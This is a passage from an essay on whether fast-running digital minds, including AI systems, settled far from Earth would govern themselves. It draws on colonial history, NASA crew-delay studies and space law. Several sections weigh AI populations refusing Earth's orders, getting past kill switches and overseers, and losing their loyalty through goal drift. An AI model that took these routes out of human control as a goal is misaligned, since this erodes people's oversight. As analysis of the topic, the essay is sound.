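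More recent historians also describe much bargaining. *Negotiation, Networks, Linkages*, a chapter on the Spanish and Portuguese empires, says that distance, time and the freedom officials allowed themselves did much to change royal policy in practice. Madrid and Lisbon also had to reach informal agreements with powerful groups in the Americas. An article from the Academy of Yuste (2024) makes a similar point about the viceroys of New Spain, the territory centred on Mexico. Their correspondence shows them working to hold together a very mixed society, although nineteenth-century historians portrayed them as petty despots.

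Spain's mainland American colonies broke away between 1810 and the mid-1820s, when the mail was better than it had ever been. Spanish mail ships had sailed regularly to the Americas since 1764. The crisis began in Europe in 1808, when Napoleon captured the Spanish king and left the colonists unsure whom to obey.

### Empires lost at the speed of electricity

British North America looks like better support for the Space Review's argument. In March 1775 Edmund Burke warned Parliament about governing across an ocean: "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution." News of the first shots of the American war, fired on 19 April, reached London only at the end of May. Delay clearly made the quarrel harder to settle.

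Jamaica, Barbados, Nova Scotia and Quebec waited months for replies from London, just as the thirteen colonies that rebelled did, but they stayed in the empire. Distance therefore can't explain why some colonies rebelled and others didn't. Caribbean planters depended on a protected British market for their sugar and on British troops in case the people they enslaved revolted. The thirteen colonies needed less protection after Britain drove France out of Canada, and they had strong views about who had the right to tax them.

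Later British history fits the claim even less well. Nova Scotia and the Province of Canada won control of their internal affairs in 1848, when steamships had already cut the time for a reply to under a month. A lasting telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1866, and Canada became a self-governing dominion the next year. In 1872, at a London banquet for the opening of the telegraph to Australia, the Colonial Secretary toasted "Telegraphic Enterprise" and "The Integrity of the British Empire". The Australian colonies federated in 1901.

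Headrick, a historian of technology, says Britain built the most complete communications network for controlling colonies. India, at the centre of that network, became independent in 1947, when London could reach Delhi by cable, radio or telephone. Indians had used the same telegraphs, railways and cheap post to organise across the subcontinent, and the Indian National Congress had been meeting since 1885. Two world wars had also left Britain much less able to pay for an empire. Most of its other colonies became independent within about 25 years of India.

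Perhaps Britain would have lost its colonies sooner if messages had travelled more slowly, though we can't test this. But nationalism did far more than distance to end the British Empire.

Colonies that stayed under slow government also had ties to the centre that did not depend on quick replies. Trade was one of the strongest. Mexican refiners extracted silver with mercury, most of which came from Spain, and the crown controlled the supply. Warships protected ports and could also blockade them. The centre appointed senior officials, who hoped for promotion, a pension or a title at home. Colonists could appeal to the Council of the Indies in Spain or to the Privy Council in London, so even people who disliked a governor had some reason to remain inside the system.

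### Crews with delayed communication

Space agencies have studied delay directly, with small groups of people. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies for NASA. Only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and designed to measure the effects of delay. The table below lists the main experiments discussed here. Its last column gives the distance from Earth at which a mind at s = 1,000 would experience the same delay in subjective time.

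| Experiment | Crew | One-way delay | Length | Matching distance at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 3 | 50 seconds | 4 of 10 tasks | 15,000 km |
| SIRIUS-17 | 6 | 5 minutes | 17 days | 90,000 km |
| SIRIUS-19 | 6 | 5 minutes | 120 days | 90,000 km |
| Mars-500 | 6 | up to 20 minutes | 520 days | up to 360,000 km |
| HI-SEAS, 2015–16 | 6 | 20 minutes | 12 months | 360,000 km |

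*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes a study in which three astronauts on the station and 18 people on the ground performed six tasks normally and four with a communication delay. Karasinski and colleagues report that in questionnaires, crews rated their well-being and the quality of communication significantly lower when there was a delay. They also described stress and frustration. The astronauts thought the test was too mild. One of the four delayed tasks was the weekly cleaning, and they asked for work that involved more discussion with the ground.

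Longer delays made crews feel alone. *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, by Palinkas, Chou and colleagues, describes NEEMO 16, an undersea mission in which the crew handled emergencies with no delay, a five-minute delay and a ten-minute delay. One participant said, "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own." In an exercise about a lionfish sting, the delay between the crew and the doctor put the patient at risk. Mission control kept responding to what the crew had been doing several minutes earlier.

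Mars-500 was a simulated flight to Mars that ran in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* describes a crew of three Russians, two Europeans and one Chinese man in a sealed facility of 550 cubic metres. They could communicate only by email and video message, and the delay changed with their simulated distance from Earth (*Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*).

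During a simulated interplanetary mission, the crew gradually told mission control less about their problems and made more decisions themselves. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) calls this "detachment". The crew had learned that they could solve problems without help. Mission control then knew less about what was happening and gave less practical advice. Trust suffered, and each side began to act on guesses about the other, especially during and after a planned loss of all contact.

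The same researchers looked for detachment in SIRIUS, a series of simulated Moon missions in the same facility, with three women and three men in each crew. The missions used a five-minute delay, although the Moon is 1.3 light-seconds away. In SIRIUS-19, the crew sent about 200 video messages in the first week and 115 to 120 a week near the end. They also mentioned problems and made requests less often. Contact rose for a while around the simulated landing, halfway through the mission.

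The SIRIUS-19 crew could telephone mission control without delay during the first ten days and again during the last ten. They made 320 calls totaling 11 hours in the first period, and 34 calls totaling 77 minutes in the last. So the crew did not go back to depending on mission control once they could talk to it freely again.

The delay may not have caused this. Crews ask more questions while they are learning the job, and people get tired after four months in a sealed building. Supolkina and colleagues mention both adaptation and fatigue as explanations, and they had no comparison crew that spent 120 days without a delay. Another study of crews in the Moscow facility, which Karasinski and colleagues summarise, found that delay had little effect on the sense of unity between crew and mission control. That sense may simply have declined with time.

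Evidence that delay weakens supervision is stronger where researchers deliberately varied the delay. In a routing exercise in NASA's HERA habitat in Houston, four out of five messages reached their destination when there was no delay, but only one in five did with a three-minute delay. HERA crews told interviewers they ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to what they were doing. Ground staff in another set of missions said delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew.

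Crews trained in special message protocols rated their contact with mission control about as effective on delayed days as on normal ones, while untrained crews rated it considerably lower. Michigan State University's *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (2026) describes a team that combined HERA experiments with computer modelling. The team concluded that delay harms teamwork by stopping people from attending to the same problem at the same time, and recommended simple messages, practice, and agreeing beforehand who should take charge.

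Many crews liked being left alone. During a 105-day pilot for Mars-500, crew members were in better moods when they had more freedom to plan their work, but the delay began at the same time, so the researchers could not separate the two effects. Some HERA crew members enjoyed having fewer interruptions and grew closer to one another, while others were severely lonely.

HI-SEAS, a habitat on the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii, delayed communications by 20 minutes each way. Its longest mission housed six people for a year. A later mission ended after a few days in February 2018, when a crew member needed hospital treatment for an electric shock. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) reports that the four volunteers in NASA's newest simulation, which finished this autumn, went more than a year without a real-time call to family or friends.

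### Matching old delays to new distances

The distances in the table of experiments are all shorter than the distance to the Moon. For minds at s = 1,000, the round trip to the Moon takes 43 subjective minutes, so the experience of a crew that waits 40 minutes for a reply is a guide to life there. Delays to the planets are comparable to those of the age of sail and steam. Dividing a historical reply time by 1,000 gives the real round-trip delay that would feel as slow to these minds, measured by how much thinking they do while they wait. A two-month reply becomes 86 minutes, the round-trip time to Jupiter.

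| Route | Approximate time for a reply | Equivalent round trip at s = 1,000 | Where that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| London–Bombay by telegraph, 1870s | 1 day | 1.4 minutes | Between the Moon and Mars |
| Liverpool–Halifax by steamship, 1840s | 25 days | 36 minutes | Mars, towards its farthest |
| London–Bombay by steamship and overland, 1850s | 2 months | 86 minutes | Jupiter |
| London–Boston under sail, 1770s | 3 months | 2.2 hours | Saturn at its nearest |
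| Cádiz–Veracruz under sail | 7 months | 5 hours | Uranus |
| London–Calcutta under sail | 1 year or more | 8.8 hours or more | Neptune or beyond |

Weather and sailing schedules changed these times a great deal, so the comparisons are rough. They also leave out the time officials spent thinking. If an official on Earth took a working day to answer, even the Moon would be about as remote to a fast-running mind as Calcutta was under sail.

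By this measure, a population at s = 1,000 would be no harder to reach than colonies that European states governed for generations. At s = 1,000,000, only a population on the Moon would face delays within the range that empires worked with. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, a population there would wait more than a subjective decade for a reply.

### Where the comparison fails

A ship that brought an order could also bring a new governor, a judge or a regiment, so governments could send force about as fast as news. Spain recovered Peru because its envoy went there, offered pardons and raised an army. A signal reaches Mars in 22 minutes at most, while a spacecraft takes about seven months, roughly 14,000 times as long. Earth could transmit a digital official by radio, but whoever controlled the receiving computer would have to agree to run it.

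The crews in these experiments were tiny groups of carefully chosen volunteers. They knew when the mission would end, and most of them could have left in an emergency, as the injured volunteer in Hawaii in effect did. HERA crews had weekly private conferences with their families, a psychologist and a doctor, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, which surveyed 64 people from HERA and SIRIUS. Astronauts on the space station depend on Earth even more. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describes a large team on the ground that commands the station and helps solve dangerous problems in real time. Earth can also send supplies or bring the crew home fairly quickly. A crew that depends on an agency in these ways can ignore an outdated message without rejecting the agency's authority.

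Colonists also lived at the same speed as the people who governed them. A king in Madrid and his viceroy in Mexico both aged a year while waiting a year for an answer, and a minister who made a mistake might still be in office when the complaint arrived. For minds running at s = 1,000, a viceroy's six-year term would last a little more than two days of Earth time.

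## Would distant populations of digital minds govern themselves by default?

A distant population of fast minds would almost certainly make most of its own decisions. Near Neptune, minds at s = 1,000 would wait about a subjective year for each answer from Earth, and nobody can run a power plant or settle a quarrel with that delay. But a population can run its own affairs without being independent.

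"Self-government" can mean three things. A population might decide daily matters for itself, which is de facto self-government. It might be legally independent, meaning other governments treat it as a state. Or it might have the power to refuse Earth's orders, whatever its legal status.

Light-speed delay directly affects only who handles a distant population's daily matters. Its legal independence depends on what governments on Earth accept, and its ability to refuse orders depends on who controls the chips, the energy supply and the kill switch. The Dutch East India Company's officials in Batavia ran their own affairs without ever becoming independent. Voyager 1 has to handle many faults alone because an exchange with Earth takes two days, but it cannot refuse a command. A population in a bunker on Earth could refuse every command if it had its own reactor and chip factory, even though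 messages reached it instantly.

### Why cultures might drift apart

Cannell's case for self-government rests on culture. He compared the time a message takes with the time a mind needs for one basic step, which he put at a millisecond for the human brain. When messages are slow by this measure, groups produce new ideas faster than they can share them, and their customs and languages split. His example was Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European languages, whose descendants grew apart over five or six thousand years. He thought modern communications had reversed the trend and that faster minds would bring it back.

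The table adds Mars, at a distance of 12 light-minutes, to Cannell's own estimates.

| Setting | Message delay divided by one mental step |
|---|---|
| Today's internet, human speed | about 10² |
| Today's internet, s = 1,000,000 | about 10⁸ |
| Mars, s = 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| Messengers on foot, human speed | more than 10⁹ |
| Today's internet, s = 1,000,000,000 | nearly 10¹¹ |
| Mars, s = 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹² |

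Cannell thought that strong central powers, and even world governments and modern markets, would be unlikely or impossible at around 10¹¹. A population on Mars would reach that level at about 70,000 times human speed.

His own comparisons show that the ratio is a loose guide to politics. He matched 10⁸ with the Roman Empire and the pre-Civil War United States, both very large states.

Delay alone also doesn't make two cultures drift steadily apart. If the minds on Mars absorbed everything Earth sent, they would always be 12 minutes behind. The gap grows only when one side produces ideas faster than the other can absorb them, which would happen between fast minds and humans at any distance. At s = 1,000, a population could produce a thousand years of books, jokes and legal precedents in one Earth year, and people could not keep up.

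Distance matters more between populations that think equally fast. If Earth had its own digital minds at s = 1,000, a round trip between them and Mars would take 16.7 subjective days. That is slightly faster than the mail between Liverpool and Halifax in the 1840s, when people on both coasts still read the same novels. The settlers might therefore stay fairly close culturally to Earth's digital minds while both grew apart from its human inhabitants, who would presumably still expect to be in charge.

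Societies of digital minds might also change more slowly per subjective year than human societies do. Languages change partly because each generation learns them afresh, and a population that did not age would have fewer new learners. Such a population could restart archived copies of its founders and ask them what they had meant.

### Could one government wait 63 years for an answer?

Henson doubts that a single polity could survive very long delays. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he points out that Magellan's expedition was out of touch for three years and suggests that the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed. He admits that he does not know how far such cases apply to sped-up minds. By his calculation, once an arithmetic error is corrected, a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience a 63-year wait for a reply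 from the far side of Earth's orbit.

Sixty-three years is still far longer than any government has had to wait for a reply. If each exchange between the United States and a distant province had taken that long, they would have completed three since the constitution took effect in 1789. They could have shared a constitution and perhaps a currency, but Congress could not have managed the province's budget. A delay that long would therefore require local government, but it would not prevent the two from being a single polity.

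His doubt hardly applies at lower speeds. At s = 1,000, the same round trip takes 23 subjective days. British authority in India survived year-long waits for generations, so a year is a reasonable test of how much delay an empire can tolerate. For minds on the Moon, a round trip would take no more than a subjective year at speeds up to about 12 million times human speed. The limit is about 12,000 times human speed for Mars at its farthest and 1,000 times for Neptune.

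### How long would a settlement depend on Earth?

The best reason to expect a new settlement to obey Earth is that it would need chips and parts from there. But chips are light, and settlers could stockpile them. If 9 per cent failed each year and spares did not deteriorate in storage, one spare for every working chip would last 11 years.

Making chips locally would take longer to arrange, because a chip industry needs mines, refineries, chemical plants and very precise machines. Suppose that settlers land with m tonnes of industrial equipment, need M tonnes for a complete industry, and can double what they have every T years. They will be self-sufficient after

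T × log₂(M/m) years

If they start with 1,000 tonnes of equipment and need a million, it must double ten times, which takes ten years at one doubling a year and 50 at one every five years. This is only a rough guess at how long they would stay dependent, since nobody knows the right numbers and fast minds might well find a simpler way to make chips. For minds at s = 1,000, the dependence would last 10,000 to 50,000 subjective years, giving them a very long time to resent the arrangement or plan a way out of it.

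Settlers could leave sooner if they accepted worse chips. If a crude local factory made chips only a hundredth as fast, minds that had run at s = 1,000 would have to run at s = 10. They could refuse Earth's orders, but a message's round trip to Earth would then last hours of their own time instead of days or weeks, which would make them much easier to supervise.

A settlement's dependence on Earth gives Earth power over it only if Earth's suppliers act together. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) describes how ownership of space infrastructure is already spread across countries. Chinese state-owned companies hold a considerable share of the mining, refining and shipping that the industry relies on. Gulf investors reportedly bought more than a fifth of the shares in SpaceX's $85 billion IPO, and Gulf money also reaches Chinese space companies. A settlement cut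 off by the United States might be able to buy from another supplier and pay with inventions sent by radio.

### Earth's economy, loyalty and slow institutions

Earth's economy would remain far larger than the settlement's for a long time. A thousand minds running at s = 1,000 on H100 chips would draw 700 megawatts, and humanity uses nearly 30,000 times that much power. If the settlement doubled its power use every year and Earth's stayed the same, the settlement would need about 15 years to catch up.

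Earth's economy also produces knowledge, which may give Earth a more durable hold over settlers than chips do. Earth could run far more digital minds than a young settlement could, and their discoveries would reach Mars within minutes. Settlers can stockpile spare parts but not research that nobody has done yet. If Earth encrypted its results and shared them only with settlements that kept to their agreements, settlers who rebelled would lose access to new research even if they made their own chips. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Earth, but they might be able to do that as trading partners without being governed by it.

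Loyalty could keep a settlement under Earth's authority without threats. People could choose emulations or train AI systems that want to follow Earth's decisions. These minds would still run their own daily affairs, but they would accept Earth's rulings when they arrived.

The minds' loyalty might not last through thousands of years of subjective experience. This is the problem of goal drift, which also affects a local overseer. Loyal minds would also have to know whom to obey. Earth's government would seem unusually stable to them, since a president elected for four years would be in office for 4,000 subjective years at s = 1,000. But if two governments on Earth both claimed their obedience, the minds could not choose between them on the basis of loyalty alone.

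Slow institutions could also contain fast members, as Sandberg suggests. The fullest description of how this might work comes from *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a two-day meeting about alien intelligence among about 25 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They discussed "Dyson Minds", hypothetical machine intelligences powered by the energy around very large black holes. A signal between two parts of such a mind might take days or years.

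The workshop concluded that such a large machine would need layers that think at different speeds. Fast controllers would act alone near the equipment, coordinators would each manage one ring of machines, and a global layer would combine their results over long periods. Most work would happen locally, and the parts would synchronise only when they had to. Over time, the slow layers could shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones.

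Earth could be the slow layer for a settlement on Mars, perhaps deciding once a year how much energy the settlement may use, which weapons to ban and where new ships may go. The analogy has a serious gap, because Curtis and colleagues describe a machine that somebody could design as a whole. Earth could shape a settlement's goals only if it controlled something the settlement needed or respected, which would have to be chips, knowledge, loyalty or an overseer.

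### Would a distant population stay in one piece?

The same factors that separate a settlement from Earth also separate settlements from one another. Curtis and colleagues suggest that signal delay may matter more than available power in determining whether a Dyson Mind is a single intelligence or a loose federation. A compact mind can stay coherent, but it cannot collect as much energy as one that spreads out. A spread-out mind might become something like an ecosystem of clusters and cultural lineages that share little more than communication protocols and sometimes compete.

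They do not treat a split as inevitable, because a coherent mind might have no maximum size if its design could adapt to longer and longer delays. But building such a mind would take steady purpose over tens of thousands of years. Even a divided swarm would probably have to cooperate to avoid collisions, since uncontrolled swarms can break up within a few orbits.

The table shows how long a question and answer would take between the most distant parts of three possible populations.

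| Population | Longest round trip | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of Mars | 0.07 s | 71 s | 20 h |
| Jupiter's moons Ganymede and Callisto | 20 s | 5.5 h | 7.5 months |
| Opposite sides of the asteroid belt | 90 min | 2 months | 170 years |

Henson expected communities only a few hundred metres across, because he wanted every member to be able to telephone every other. A government can manage with much slower communication. If an answer within one subjective day is enough, a polity can extend 13 million kilometres at s = 1,000, which would cover all of Jupiter's large moons. At s = 1,000,000 it can extend 13,000 kilometres, just enough to cover the surface of Mars. Populations scattered around the asteroid belt would face delays between one another similar to their delays to Earth, so an independent belt would probably become many small states.

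The likely political unit is therefore a single settlement or a group of settlements on one planet. Even that could split if its members ran at different speeds. By Henson's estimate, 2.8 billion minds could live within telephone range of one another at 100,000 times human speed, but only 2,800 at 100 million times. He joked about "a physics-enforced oligarchy". In a settlement with both groups, the fast group would experience a thousand years for every year the slow group did, and it might regard the slow majority much as the settlers regarded Earth.

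Small units would be easier for Earth to bargain with or cut off one at a time, but there would be more of them to watch.

### Who has jurisdiction under space law?

Space law starts from the assumption that a state on Earth is responsible for everything people send into space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars any state from claiming territory in space, but under Article VIII a state keeps "jurisdiction and control" over an object on its registry and over the object's personnel. Article VII makes the launching state liable for damage the object does to other countries or their citizens. Article VI makes states responsible for private activities in space, which require "authorization and continuing supervision".

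A state must register a space object to retain jurisdiction over it, according to Tăiatu and Hobe in *Registration of Space Objects*. A data centre built in California, registered in the United States and landed on Mars would remain under American law, and in practice so would any minds running on it. It would make little difference whether a court treated the minds as personnel or as equipment.

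A court might decide that they were neither. Perry (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, points out that Article VIII mentions only personnel and, read narrowly, might not cover passengers or settlers. Minds could also arrive without a launch. LaRivee and Petit note that the treaty deals with objects and that "space data is not launched", so no legal framework settles who owns such data. An emulation that travelled from India to Mars by radio and ran on an American computer would raise the same difficulty about a person.

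The larger gap in the law concerns settlements that build themselves. An object made on Mars from Martian materials was never launched from Earth, so no state has it on its registry. Perry describes how the link to Earth can weaken even before a settlement uses local materials. For example, parts may travel as unregistered cargo, or a station may combine components from so many countries that nobody can tell which state has jurisdiction over which part. The space lawyer Stephen Gorove argued decades ago that a structure assembled from a state's registered parts remains under that state's jurisdiction, but his argument covers only parts from Earth.

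Jurisdiction could follow nationality instead, as it already does in Antarctica, where an American scientist who injures somebody at a Russian base is subject to American law. Perry warns that such rules would fail for anyone with no Earth nationality. A mind first created on Mars might have none, and a court would face a new question in deciding whether a copy of an American emulation was American. Another reform he considers would have operators register each object in one country of their choice, as shipowners do. That would cover minds with no nationality, but it would also let the founders of a settlement pick the government that supervised them least.

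As a settlement replaced imported equipment with its own, it would thus need fewer supplies from Earth, and Earth's legal authority over it would weaken. Once it could make everything it needed, it would have the power to refuse Earth's orders, and the law would be unclear about who was entitled to give them. The settlement would not automatically become legally independent, though. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of any part of a celestial body, so governments that wanted to recognise a Martian state would have to explain how it could own its territory, or change the treaty.

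### What would count as continuing supervision?

The treaty does not define continuing supervision. *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (Montgomery, 2018) describes the confusion the requirement has caused for the US government and companies with new kinds of business in space. The space lawyers Martin and Freeland argue that the duty applies to private missions even when they use AI, so a state could not escape it by saying that a machine made the decision.

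Signal delay alone probably does not breach the duty of continuing supervision. NASA still manages Voyager 1 despite the delay, and reports can be continuous even if each one arrives late. If "continuing" required a state to be able to intervene before anything went wrong, no state could lawfully license even a simple private probe to the outer planets.

Fast minds are difficult to supervise because they do so much between one instruction and the next. Suppose that a subjective year passes during each exchange, as it would near Neptune at s = 1,000 or on Mars at about s = 22,000. Supervision would then resemble an annual audit of a company. The auditor can find fraud, demand changes and have the licence withdrawn, but the managers run the company. Many people would accept this level of supervision for a business, but few would accept it for a prison or a weapons laboratory.

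A licence could set reporting intervals in subjective time. Minds running at s = 1,000 that reported every three subjective months would send a report every 2.2 hours of Earth time, or about 4,000 a year. People could not read so many carefully, so the state would need fast auditors of its own, either on Earth or beside the settlement. The negotiators of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty had no reason to consider whether a state still supervises a settlement if only the state's software reads the reports.

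Article XII of the treaty also requires stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other states, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable advance notice. A week's notice would give minds at s = 1,000 about 19 subjective years to prepare, and human inspectors would then need seven months to reach Mars. The requirement does not cover a data centre floating free in space.

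The state that launched a settlement could be liable for harm it had no practical way to prevent. It might respond by keeping tight control over chips and leases from the start. A less careful government might try to disown the settlement once the first serious claim arrived.

### Would Earth owe them self-rule?

A settlement able to govern itself would not necessarily have a right to do so. That right depends first on whether digital minds have moral and political standing, and the answer may differ between an AI system and an emulation.

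The argument for standing is easiest to make for emulations. An emulation of a citizen would remember voting and would have the same plans, attachments and political opinions as the person it came from. If people deserve a say in the laws that govern them because they can understand those laws and suffer under them, an emulation that could do both would have the same claim. Its claim would be stronger if it ran on a lease, because it would then live only as long as strangers renewed their permission, which is a kind of subjection even if they always renewed it.

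Pope Leo XIV (2026) took the opposite view in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his address of 30 October to a meeting on AI. He said that machines are "tools, not persons", that they have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human oversight. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, endorsed these views in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

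The Pope's argument about experience depends on what the systems are like. He discussed artificial intelligence but not emulations. Someone could accept his argument about today's AI and still think a faithful copy of a human brain had experiences, though others would deny that any computation could.

The Pope's argument about responsibility does not depend on consciousness, and it is strong wherever a person or company really controls the machine. A company that could blame its software for an injury would have less reason to be careful. The argument is weaker for a self-sufficient settlement. If nobody on Earth could have prevented the harm, holding someone on Earth responsible would be a formality, and the victims might be better off if they could sue the settlement. The Pope might well answer that people should not create such a settlement. In the same address, he said that a reliable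 system that serves people is more valuable than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

Votes also call for caution because whoever builds digital minds can choose what those minds want. A company could fill a settlement with a million minds that sincerely demanded independence but also wanted the company to run all their affairs. Recognising their right to self-rule would then give the company's shareholders control of the planet.

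### Representation and the passing of generations

If digital minds were owed a say, Earth might offer them seats in a legislature instead of independence. A settlement could send a copy of one of its members to serve as a delegate. Cannell estimated that one mind contains about 10¹⁴ bytes of data. Even the large relay network that Pénot and Balakrishnan proposed would take 11 to 63 days to carry that much from Mars. At s = 1,000, the delegate's constituents would live through 30 to 174 years before the full copy arrived. Later updates could be much quicker, because the settlement would need to send only the changes.

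The pace of Earth's politics would be harder to fix. If the legislature passed one law a week, the settlers would see a new law every 19 subjective years. A four-year term would outlast any mandate they could have given. Settlers could replace their delegate every clock day, after 2.7 subjective years, but each delegate would serve for only that day.

This kind of representation could work for a few slow-moving issues that also affect Earth, such as weapons, trade and the ownership of asteroids. It would not be a fair substitute for local government, because people would get a vote on how to run their own town only once every 19 years.

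Consent also becomes outdated quickly. The founders of a settlement might freely agree before departure to accept Earth's authority. At s = 1,000, a human generation of 30 years takes 11 days, so 33 generations would fit into the first clock year. If new minds replaced old ones at that rate, nearly everyone would soon be living under a promise made by remote ancestors. If Earth debated a question for 30 days, the people who received the answer might be the great-grandchildren of those who had asked.

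Digital minds need not die, and founders who were still running could reasonably be held to what they had signed. The argument from generations is therefore strongest in a settlement that keeps creating new minds. Earth could partly answer it by letting each new mind choose between staying and moving to a settlement with different rules, provided that settlement had hardware to run it.

### Settlements that nobody could restrain

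A right to self-rule does not include a right to attack others. A self-sufficient settlement might build weapons, seize asteroids that others were using, or launch ships to found more settlements like itself. If attack were easier than defence in space, each settlement would have reason to fear the others and perhaps to strike first. If defence were easier, outsiders could not rescue the victims of a cruel settlement.

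The victims of tyranny in a distant settlement would probably be its own members. Independence from Earth would not make them free, since whoever controlled the processors could pause, copy or delete everyone else. At s = 1,000, one clock year of tyranny would last a thousand subjective years. Spanish colonists often used their freedom to suspend royal orders at the expense of Indigenous labourers, and those in control of a settlement could likewise use its independence to exploit other minds.

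The settlers' claim to self-rule is strongest for matters that concern only those who have agreed to them, and weakest for weapons, launches and the treatment of minds who cannot leave. A local overseer could enforce limits in those three areas while the settlement governed itself in everything else. The settlers could fairly ask for something in return, because Earth would be their most powerful neighbour and they would have no overseer on Earth.

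### When each outcome is likely

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Earth directs most decisions | Speedups near 10, or minds on the Moon at up to about s = 1,000 with fast decisions on Earth; working leases |
| The settlement runs its own affairs under Earth's law | Higher speedups or longer distances; imported chips, lasting loyalty or a reliable overseer; few laws, which change slowly |
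| Legal independence by agreement | Local chip production; governments that accept the minds' political standing; limits on weapons and cruelty that both sides can check |
| The settlement refuses Earth's orders | Local chips and energy; no effective kill switch or overseer; rival governments on Earth, or weak ties to it |

Local government under Earth's law seems most likely for the first decades of a settlement at s = 1,000. Delay would make more centralised government impractical, and the settlers' need for chips would make it dangerous to defy Earth openly. At s = 1,000,000, Earth's law would be little more than a founding charter anywhere beyond the Moon, though the settlers would still need the chips.

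What happens after that depends on the terms in place when the settlement can first make its own good chips. Earth would see the factory being built for a year or more, and this would be its last chance to bargain from the stronger position. Agreeing on terms before the first launch would be wiser, because by the time the factory opened, the settlers would have had thousands of subjective years to decide what they wanted.
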